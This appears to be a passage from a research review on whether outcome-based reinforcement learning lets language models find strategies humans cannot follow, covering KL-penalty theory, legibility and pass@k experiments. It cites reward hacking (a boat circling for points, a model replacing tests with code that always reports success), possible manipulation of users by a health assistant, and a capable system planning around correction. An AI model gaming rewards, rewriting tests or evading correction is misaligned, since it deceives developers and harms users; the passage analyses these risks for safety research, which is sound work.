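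Legibility also depends on the level at which one examines a strategy. Suppose a developer asks a model to make a slow program run faster. The plan might be to find the slowest part and rewrite it. The method might be to store results in a table so that the program doesn't calculate them twice. A single step is one edited line, and the internal computation is the arithmetic in the network that produced the line. A strategy can be strange at any of these levels and ordinary at the others. A thousand edits that each make sense might together speed up the program without following any plan that the developer could state. This would be a low-level strategy, one that works through a pattern of individual steps or internal computations without following from a plan in general concepts.

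Premise 3 has to mean that outcome training makes models harder to follow at some level where people could previously follow them. The internal computation of base models is already hard to read, so if the premise meant only that, it would give no particular reason to worry about outcome training.

A comment on Demski's post ranks four kinds of system by how much of that readability they keep:

1. Pretrained models with a little training on human feedback, which other software guides through longer tasks.
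2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures that keep the text honest about how the model reaches its answer.
3. The same models without those measures, so that the text may turn into a private shorthand.
4. Models that pass information to themselves as lists of numbers instead of words, which researchers call neuralese.

The commenter predicted that each item on the list would be more capable and less safe than the one before, and that companies would move down the list. The predicted order of safety is more plausible than the predicted order of capability. The o3 phrase, for example, is shorthand that may give the model no advantage.

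### Four test cases

The distinctions matter because well-known examples of strange machine solutions differ in exactly these respects.

| Case | New to people? | Better than human practice? | Legible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes, in 2016 | Unclear for the move itself | The plan, after the game |
| A perfect chess endgame line | Mostly | Yes | Single moves, but often no plan |
| A huge case-check proof | Yes | Yes | The method and each step, but not the whole |
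| A boat that circles for points | Yes, to its designers | No | Yes, at a glance |

Move 37 is less illegible than its reputation suggests, since Fan Hui could explain its purpose in ordinary Go terms. Only the judgement that the trade was worthwhile in that position was hard to explain.

A chess tablebase is a much better example. It gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, and so shows which moves keep a win. Programs build it by working backward from every possible checkmate. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can check that each move is legal and see that the line ends in checkmate, but for long stretches they cannot explain why one move wins and a similar one draws. John Nunn, a grandmaster and mathematician, wrote several books drawing general advice from smaller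 tablebases, so people can understand parts of them with enough effort.

No neural network or reward produced these lines. Chess itself contains winning strategies that people cannot read, regardless of the method used to find them, and this supports premise 3 as a possibility. But the seven-piece tables take up many terabytes, far more than a network playing the same endings could memorize. The network would have to rely on regularities, and people might be able to learn those too.

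*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) develops a similar idea into a general argument. Any physical system has limited memory, computing power and energy, so it can't treat every situation as unique and has to group those that call for the same treatment. Li argues that to predict a complicated world within these limits, a system must represent it with separate, reusable parts, much like words or logical symbols. If this is right, even a very alien strategy has some structure that people could try to describe.

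However, the argument does not show that a machine's concepts would be legible to people. Li derives the limit on the complexity of each change of state from the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that energy per bit, a 1,000-watt computer could erase more than 10²³ bits a second. A limit that high does not force the machine's concepts to be simple enough for people, and nothing in the argument implies that they are the concepts people use.

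The third case is a proof that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced by computer in 2016. The problem is to color every whole number from 1 up to some limit red or blue, so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same color. This is possible only if the limit is 7,824 or lower. To show that it is impossible for 7,825, the program split the possible colorings into a vast number of cases and found a contradiction in each. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Its plan is easy to follow and any single step is easy to check, but it contains no short explanation of why 7,825 is the first limit that fails. People can still rely on the result because a simple program can check the entire proof.

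In the last case, a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to collect points without finishing the race. Byrnes describes the boat in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* as "spinning in circles while on fire". This is a reward hack, a way of getting a high score that defeats the purpose of the reward. Something like premise 1 holds here too, because outcome training led the program to a strategy that imitating human racers would hardly have taught it. But anyone who watches the boat for a few seconds understands what it is doing, so behavior can be unintended without being illegible.

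None of these cases supports premise 4, because the strategies humans cannot read do no harm and the one harmful strategy is easy to read. Premise 4 therefore needs a separate argument.

### Why alignment would need human concepts

Demski describes two approaches to giving an AI system human values. The older one, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is to define those values formally, because only formal definitions allow mathematical guarantees. This looks extremely hard, since human values involve nearly every informal concept people have. The newer approach relies on language models having already learned these concepts from text. When asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, GPT-4 doesn't suggest eliminating all life, although that would also eliminate cancer.

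Many current alignment methods depend on someone or something being able to connect a concept such as "harm" with what the model is actually doing. Developers write principles in ordinary language and train a model to follow them. People, or other models, judge whether an answer is honest or harmful. Monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of deception, and interpretability researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to ideas people can name.

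Silver and Sutton's example of a health assistant shows how the connection could fail. Suppose the assistant is rewarded for improving a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and learns to improve all three through the timing and wording of its messages. If its strategy is to remind the user to go to bed at eleven, a reviewer can judge it immediately. But if it chooses among thousands of small variations in wording based on the last month of data, and no simpler description predicts its choices, the reviewer can read every message, confirm that the measurements improved, and may still be unable to tell whether the assistant is manipulating the user, perhaps by making them anxious. That depends on what the pattern of messages does to a person, which individual messages may not reveal.

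The model's own concepts could fail too. Demski points to adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them, though a person would not. They suggest that a network's version of a concept matches the human one in ordinary cases but departs from it in odd places. Such concepts, in Demski's words, "are not robust to optimization", so outcome training can make the problem worse. If a model tries many strategies and uses its concept of harm to rule some out, the remaining ones will include harmful strategies that the model misjudges as harmless. The further these strategies are from anything in human text, the less reason there is to expect the concept to classify them correctly.

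Premise 4 is plausible in this form, but "fail" is too strong. A reviewer who can't follow a strategy may still know its purpose, its limits and many of its effects. The methods become less reliable as strategies become harder to follow, and how much that matters depends on what else people can check.

### Objections and replies

People often rely on results without understanding the process that produced them. For example, a program can verify the whole 200-terabyte proof, so it doesn't matter that no one can read it all. Some commenters on Demski's post found this hopeful for language too. One argued that if a model invented its own language for mathematics, the language would probably be quite intelligible, because an automatic checker would keep it tied to valid proofs. Another replied that Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the *abc* conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, is barely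 intelligible even though he wrote it in something like mathematical English. A checker can guarantee that every step of a proof is valid without making the proof easier to understand.

Checking the result is enough for a formal proof, since the only question is whether the theorem is true. Most tasks can go wrong in more ways, and a check covers only what it tests. Byrnes mentions a programming task in which a model could score highly by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. He also imagines an AI system that raises a user's step count by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. A better check would catch either trick, but somebody has to think of the trick first, and people do that by understanding how the task could go wrong.

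Testing a strategy many times can still miss a low rate of harm. If the strategy causes harm in a fraction $p$ of cases, the probability that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.3%, a thousand trials would all go well about 5% of the time. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a harm rate of around 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful outcomes in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the testers recognize harm when they see it. Someone who understands why a strategy works can often tell in advance which untested situations would make it fail.

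A second reason for optimism is that people often find explanations later. Fan's account of move 37 is one example, and *Learning to Play* mentions a book on the new ideas in Go theory that AlphaGo opened up for human masters. This delay is only an inconvenience in science and games, but it can be a serious problem for alignment, because people need to judge a strategy before a model acts on it, or at least before its effects become hard to undo. The known examples are also too encouraging, since people write books about the strategies they managed to explain.

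Silver and Sutton suggest correcting a system as it runs, without anyone having to understand its methods first. In their proposal, signs of human concern or distress would change the reward, so a system told to make paperclips would get a new goal long before it used up the Earth's resources. This reduces the need for legibility where harm shows up quickly and people can tell what caused it. It would do little about slow or hidden side effects, such as users gradually becoming dependent on a health assistant. Byrnes also objects that a sufficiently capable system would anticipate the correction and plan around it, as it would any other obstacle.

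Finally, legible strategies can do harm too. A model that lies to its users in plain English may do more damage than one that plays Go incomprehensibly. But when developers can understand a strategy, they can notice a problem, such as the boat going in circles, and change the reward. According to a comment on Demski's post, honest written reasoning is similar in that it doesn't give a model good values, but it lets developers notice when they have failed to instill them and try again.

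## How far reward can move a model from what it already writes

Premise 2 is that outcome training can take a language model to strategies that its base model almost never produces. This is difficult because training reinforces only the successes that the model samples. Suppose the base model finds a working strategy for some problem once in 10,000 attempts. About one in 625 groups of 16 answers would then contain a success. A training run that returns to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times could still find the strategy, though slowly.

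A model is much less likely to produce a strategy that needs several unfamiliar steps. If a solution needs ten such steps, and the model takes the right step a tenth of the time at each point, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in 10 billion. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write about 100 trillion tokens for each success. It would typically propose any one of the steps within about ten tries, but an outcome reward requires all ten in the same attempt.

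### The best policy under a KL penalty

When developers use a KL penalty with the base model as the reference, the problem of finding the best policy has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy gives a text $x$ the probability

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

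where $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability for the text, $r(x)$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how strongly the evidence favours it, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the strength of the evidence. At $\beta = 0.1$, a text with reward 1 gains a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, over a text with reward 0. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is about 148. Korbak and colleagues were considering rewards based on human preferences, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to RLVR, where only the source of the reward differs.

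Suppose one strategy earns a reward of 1 and everything else the model might write earns 0. If the base model writes that strategy with probability 0.0001, its odds start at about 1 to 10,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%.

| Base probability of the strategy | β | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 69% |
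| 1 in a trillion | 0.1 | about 2 in 100 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.02 | almost 100% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, so the result depends heavily on this setting. The formula describes the optimal policy, which training may not find. With a weak enough penalty, the optimal policy would use the one-in-a-trillion strategy in the last row nearly every time, but the model would need about a trillion attempts to come across it once. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target policy from reaching it.

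Real training also differs from the formula in other ways. GRPO and similar methods optimise objectives that only approximate the one in the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula also treats every text as separately adjustable, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Success on one problem can therefore change what the model tries on another, so training might find things that sampling on a single problem never would.

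The formula multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Suppose an ordinary method has a base probability of 10%, an unusual one has 0.01%, and both solve the problem. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ordinary method rises to about 99.9% and the unusual one to about 0.1%, so the ratio is still a thousand to one. The unusual method can overtake the ordinary one only if it gets a higher reward. If the reward measures a program's speed and is 0.5 for the ordinary method and 1 for the unusual one, the unusual one rises to about 12% at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 96% at $\beta = 0.05$. So we should expect strategies like move 37 mainly on problems where familiar methods fail, or where the reward keeps rising with the quality of the result.

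Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, every policy that writes only top-scoring texts earns the same reward. That includes a policy that always gives the same answer, a failure that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. The reward therefore doesn't determine how probability is divided among the successful strategies. The division depends partly on chance, because training reinforces whichever strategies the model happens to sample early, so a rare strategy may take over or vanish.

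### The Invisible Leash

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash* that the sampling obstacle limits RLVR in general. They claim that RLVR mostly sharpens, making answers the base model could already produce more likely, and rarely discovers solutions that the base model practically never produces. Their central theorem concerns correct answers to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. The model never samples these answers, so training on its own samples can't make them more likely. As Wu and colleagues admit, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real language models, which give every token a probability above zero.

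They therefore add a version for answers with a probability below a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, and derive an upper limit on the probability that such an answer can reach without deliberate exploration. The limit is very loose. Even if the penalty is so strong that a reward of 1 multiplies a text's odds by only 2.7, and the model has moved just 0.01 nats from its base model (nats measure KL divergence in natural logarithms), the limit would allow an answer with a base probability near zero to reach 38%. The theorem is compatible with a tight limit on how far reward can raise the probability of such answers, but doesn't prove one.

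Wu and colleagues are more cautious in a revised version of their paper, whose title states that RLVR "may or may not" escape its origin. They note that reweighting can make solutions the base model rarely produces likely enough to appear in practice. They also give a counterexample to their earlier claim that RLVR always makes a model's output less varied. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, raising the right one to 50% makes the output more varied.

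The defensible part of the claim is that training on outcome rewards won't find a solution in any practical number of attempts if the base model almost never writes it and nothing else in training makes it more likely.

### The price of poor coverage

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses a coverage coefficient to measure how poorly the base model covers good answers. For each answer, the probability under the best policy with the KL penalty is divided by the probability under the base model, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model to see a good one by chance. In the 69% example, it is about 6,900.

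Their main theorem shows that any method that learns about a model by drawing answers from it must, in the worst case, draw about as many answers as the coverage coefficient, unless it can score a sizeable share of all possible answers. The coefficient cannot exceed $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, because a stronger penalty keeps the best policy closer to the base model. The proof constructs a case with one good answer and no clue to where it is. A method can then try parameter settings blindly, which takes exponentially many attempts, or sample from the base model until the answer turns up.

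Foster and colleagues distinguish the work of generating answers from the work of scoring them. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the base model and at first has a pair of answers scored only if it differs enough from the pairs already scored. It can learn from few scores even when coverage is poor, but it still has to generate many answers. This helps when human raters do the scoring, because their time is expensive. It helps RLVR much less, because checking a boxed numerical answer takes almost no computing, while generating answers takes up most of it.

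In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) find the same barrier for simple versions of the methods developers use. If the base model solves a problem with probability $\alpha$, the number of attempts needed to make success reliable grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than picking tokens at random, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In their simulations, success probabilities that started near zero stayed there under outcome rewards, but rose when a reward checked the answer after every token.

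These results are about simplified models. In both papers, training in effect changes only a network's last layer, while ordinary reinforcement learning can also change the features beneath it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also assume that each problem has exactly one correct sequence of tokens. A real proof can take many forms, and what matters is the total probability of all of them. A worst case with one hidden answer and no hints is also unlike most mathematics, where progress on one problem often helps with the next. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists as an open question when right-or-wrong rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision.

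### Ways past the obstacle

The ten-step example takes about 10 billion tries if the model has to find all ten steps in one attempt, with nothing to guide it before the end. With partial rewards, if a checker could confirm each step and the model kept each step it found, it would need only about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under an extra assumption about the best policy. In their result, exploring token by token depends on the model's coverage of single tokens, which is much better than its coverage of whole answers.

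AlphaGo's value network gave it this kind of guidance, but a similar signal is harder to find for a language model. Somebody has to know what a good intermediate step looks like, or the developer has to estimate a step's worth by having the model finish from that point many times. In the example, a correct first step raises the chance of success from one in 10 billion to one in a billion, a difference too small to detect with any practical number of completions.

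Easier problems can supply the missing training signal. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that has to apply a series of operations in the right order. The model can already perform each operation, and its reward depends only on the final result. Beyond a certain length, the training signal at the start is exponentially weak, and the model is practically stuck. But if the training set mixes lengths, the model learns the short problems first, which makes slightly longer ones solvable, and so on. If the gaps between lengths are large, the model makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves abruptly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths, and with some sparse mixtures it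 stayed stuck on the longer ones.

A curriculum can reduce the number of attempts a model needs, but a model with a bad start still needs many. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner concentrates on the problems it currently gets wrong. Without this curriculum, the number of attempts grows with the coverage coefficient divided by the error rate the developer will accept. With it, the number grows with the coefficient plus one over the error rate. For a coefficient of 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, that reduces a million attempts to roughly 10,100, leaving aside factors that the two methods share. For a coefficient of 10 billion, the learner would still need roughly 10 billion attempts with the curriculum.

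In self-play, AlphaGo faced opponents that improved as it did, and every game had a winner, so there was always something to reinforce. A language model can fail a hard problem on every attempt, which leaves no success to reinforce. A model could set its own problems, but it would need to produce problems at the right level, each with a check that wrong answers can't pass. That is more feasible in formal mathematics than in medicine.

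A curriculum works particularly well when a new strategy combines skills that the model can practise separately. Suppose easier problems each require one or two of the ten steps, and training on them raises the probability of every step from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of the whole solution then rises from one in 10 billion to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, before the model has ever solved the hard problem. This is the most plausible way for premise 2 to be true. The base model would almost never have written the complete solution, although each step was familiar. People might then be able to follow every step, but they might still not see why the whole solution works.

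Many small updates can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Each one slightly changes what the model samples, so the next update starts from different attempts. Wu and colleagues also allow for this, describing how probability may gradually spread to answers whose probability was once negligible. In the formula for the optimum, the equivalent is to replace the reference model with the latest trained model and start again. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-trillion strategy would reach about 2 in 100 million after one round, 1 in 2,000 after two and 91% after three. These figures again assume perfect optimisation. In practice, the first round would probably miss the strategy unless related successes made it more likely.

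Search addresses the sampling problem directly. It was AlphaGo's largest advantage, because AlphaGo could try one improbable move thousands of times in the same position. Developers can also let a language model branch from promising partial solutions and train it on the branches that succeed, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. But this method needs a way to tell which partial solutions are promising, and partial rewards have the same problem.

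The KL penalty pulls the model back toward a reference model. Weakening or dropping it allows a rare strategy to become common but doesn't help the model find that strategy. AlphaGo's nearest equivalent to the penalty was the prior from human games, whose influence on the search faded as simulations accumulated. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model doesn't fade in this way.

All of these routes are possible for language models, and several are ordinary practice in some form. The theory therefore doesn't refute premise 2, but it does make isolated leaps unlikely. A model should be able to get far from its base model if a series of solvable problems leads there, but should rarely do so if the series has a gap.

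### Close to the base model but far from people

Keeping a trained model close to its base model doesn't guarantee that it will behave like the people whose text it learned from, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The base model only estimates what people do. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1%. A trained agent that matches the base model, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

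Their main argument has four steps:

1. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that people would in fact never take, so it gives them some probability.
2. Reinforcement learning can pick out such actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, along the lines of "search for whatever brings the most reward".
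4. A predictor that prefers simple explanations gives simple behaviors more probability than complicated ones, so it is especially slow to rule these policies out.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis about how people act, there is a second on which people act in exactly the same way until some event happens, and maximise reward from then on. If the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their relative weight depends only on the length of their programs. If the second program is 30 bits longer, the second hypothesis has about a billionth of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then switches to maximising reward therefore has a total KL divergence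 from the predictor of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and a simple, unprecedented one nearly always remains. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

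They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of the base model played a student, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because either it stopped affecting the agent's behavior once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget for each conversation of 256 tokens.

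With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of this budget at the start to establish the silence, and very little after that. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, the same strategy only partly worked. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

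A KL limit of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the base model does once in 22,026 conversations. A limit of 20 nats does the same for something the base model does once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even once in 22,000 conversations. Move 37 was close to human play by the same measure, because its probability in human play was 1 in 10,000 and an agent would need 9.2 nats to play it with certainty.

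The experiment supports only part of the argument. The teacher's silence was simple, but not because it maximised reward, so the third step remains untested, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and real language models resemble it only loosely. The theorem shows that a policy that incurs little penalty exists, but not that training will find it. Simple behaviors such as silence are probably among the easiest to find.

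Anyone who reads the transcript can also see what the teacher is doing by staying silent. But a policy with a short description can still be hard to follow. A program that works out perfect chess endgames can be quite short, and its moves still baffle grandmasters.

*The Invisible Leash* is therefore less reassuring than it might seem. Even if RLVR only sharpens what the base model already does, the model's low-probability behavior includes things no person would do, and sharpening can make them common. Total KL divergence is a better warning sign than the per-token average, because averaging over a long conversation can hide one decisive change in behavior.

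Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about people assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the model would ask a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of human behavior is among those hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this model also stays close to how people behave. Nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping an agent away from radically inhuman behavior could limit how far it exceeds human ability.

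## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In theory, outcome training can lead to discovery when a series of solvable problems builds up to it, but the theory doesn't show how often ordinary training provides such a series. Researchers have tried to find out by giving a base model and its trained version the same problems, with many attempts at each. If training only sharpens abilities the base model already has, the base model should eventually solve everything the trained model solves, whereas if training leads to discovery, some problems should stay practically out of the base model's reach.

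Most of these studies allow 256 attempts per problem, and few allow more than 1,024. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Failing 256 times therefore shows that correct answers are rare, which is a weaker claim than the "practically never" in premise 2.

### Base models catch up

The present dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems in mathematics and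 science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

In one run that shows how the gap develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on those problems and 821 others.

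| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is far more reliable but solves fewer different problems. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes the model always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

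The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard problems for school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 with repeated attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those. The exception could be a small discovery or luck in sampling.

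Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability per token and is low when a text is predictable to a model. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. But an average over tokens can miss a single improbable step that the answer depends on. In a 1,000-token answer, replacing one certain token with one as improbable as move 37 (about 1 in 10,000) raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

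The base model still had higher pass@k at large k after most changes to the training method. Six algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised the trained model's pass@k slightly at large k, but it stayed below the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range. The trained model also scored lower at large k when it was sampled at a higher temperature (a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely) to make its output as varied as the base model's.

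DeepSeek did improve a 7-billion-parameter model by training it to imitate solutions written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. The trained model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each had, so a network of this size can learn to solve problems that its base model misses.

Yue and colleagues contrast their results with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving at Go with no obvious ceiling. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so training from scratch would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem but creates another, because attempts that depart from what the model already writes are usually nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes them even less likely. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration, and tasks in which a model can act, see the result and try something else. Their own experiments reward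 a single answer, so they provide little evidence about agents that learn over many rounds of interaction.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k can give a model credit for guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such lucky guesses inflate the base model's score at large k. They propose counting an answer only if the reasoning is also correct and complete.

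They compared the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards. The base model caught up under the usual count, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorized the solutions.

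The trained model's advantage did not appear on every test. On two easier tests, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, so training had little to add. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found a large deficit, the trained model showed no improvement even under the stricter count. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes physics and answers in many forms, while the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

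There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each one several times. The trained model's advantage on AIME held whether they required one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves and found that the base model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. However, a model judge may mark a messy solution as incomplete even when its reasoning is sound, so part of the gap could reflect how clearly the trained model writes.

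Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. For school-level problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For the hardest AIME problems, excluding those that a model could guess, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. Luck evidently doesn't explain all the correct answers, although these samples are small and come from easier problems or a smaller model.

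Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to reinforce sound reasoning when it leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts are sound, and that sound attempts give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so sound attempts have an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. This explains why training favours sound reasoning that the model already produces, so the result is compatible with pure sharpening. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training will favour a flawed shortcut if it gives the right answer more often than careful reasoning.

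The stricter count weakens the claim that the base model already has every ability of the trained model. But the problems that matter most for premise 2 are those for which the base model finds no sound solution. An average over 30 problems doesn't show which ones these are, and the base model might still find sound solutions to them with more than 1,024 attempts.

### Starting from complete failure

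Some researchers suspected that the early tests had stopped too soon or covered too few kinds of task. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more varied problems, a method they called ProRL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that ProRL extended the model's abilities on tasks where the base model did poorly, especially puzzles made of letters arranged on a grid. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k. Because the training problems were so varied, it is hard to tell which ones produced the gains.

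Sun and colleagues therefore built a more controlled test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots carrying strips of coloured tape. A factory has only two kinds of working part. One removes the colour at the front of the strip and directs the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in this form during pretraining.

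In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement, as one would expect when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test robots that a factory sorted correctly. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its factories passing every test. Each training step used 768 answers, so a complete solution would appear at most about once every 13 steps.

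They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved essentially all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden mastery after a long period without visible progress. Huang and colleagues saw similar jumps in their curriculum experiments.

This is the clearest evidence of discovery among these experiments. The model went from failing every attempt to solving nearly every puzzle, and no person or stronger model showed it a solution. Partial credit for test cases still rewards the result, because it doesn't depend on the reasoning that produced the factory. But the experiment shows only that the solutions were new to the model. People designed the puzzles, and a player could presumably follow a factory made from two simple parts.

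The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice at recognizing repeating patterns of colours led to near-complete mastery of the sequence puzzles, while practice at reading the colours as binary numbers did not, although the two kinds of practice were about equally hard. A series of problems evidently has to teach the parts of the solution that the model lacks.

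### New combinations and new situations

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can use what it has learned in new situations. They trained the same small model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems came in six kinds, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The reward was again all or nothing, but this time the model could already solve some of the easier problems before this training. After about 200 steps, its success rate on these problems jumped to around 70%.

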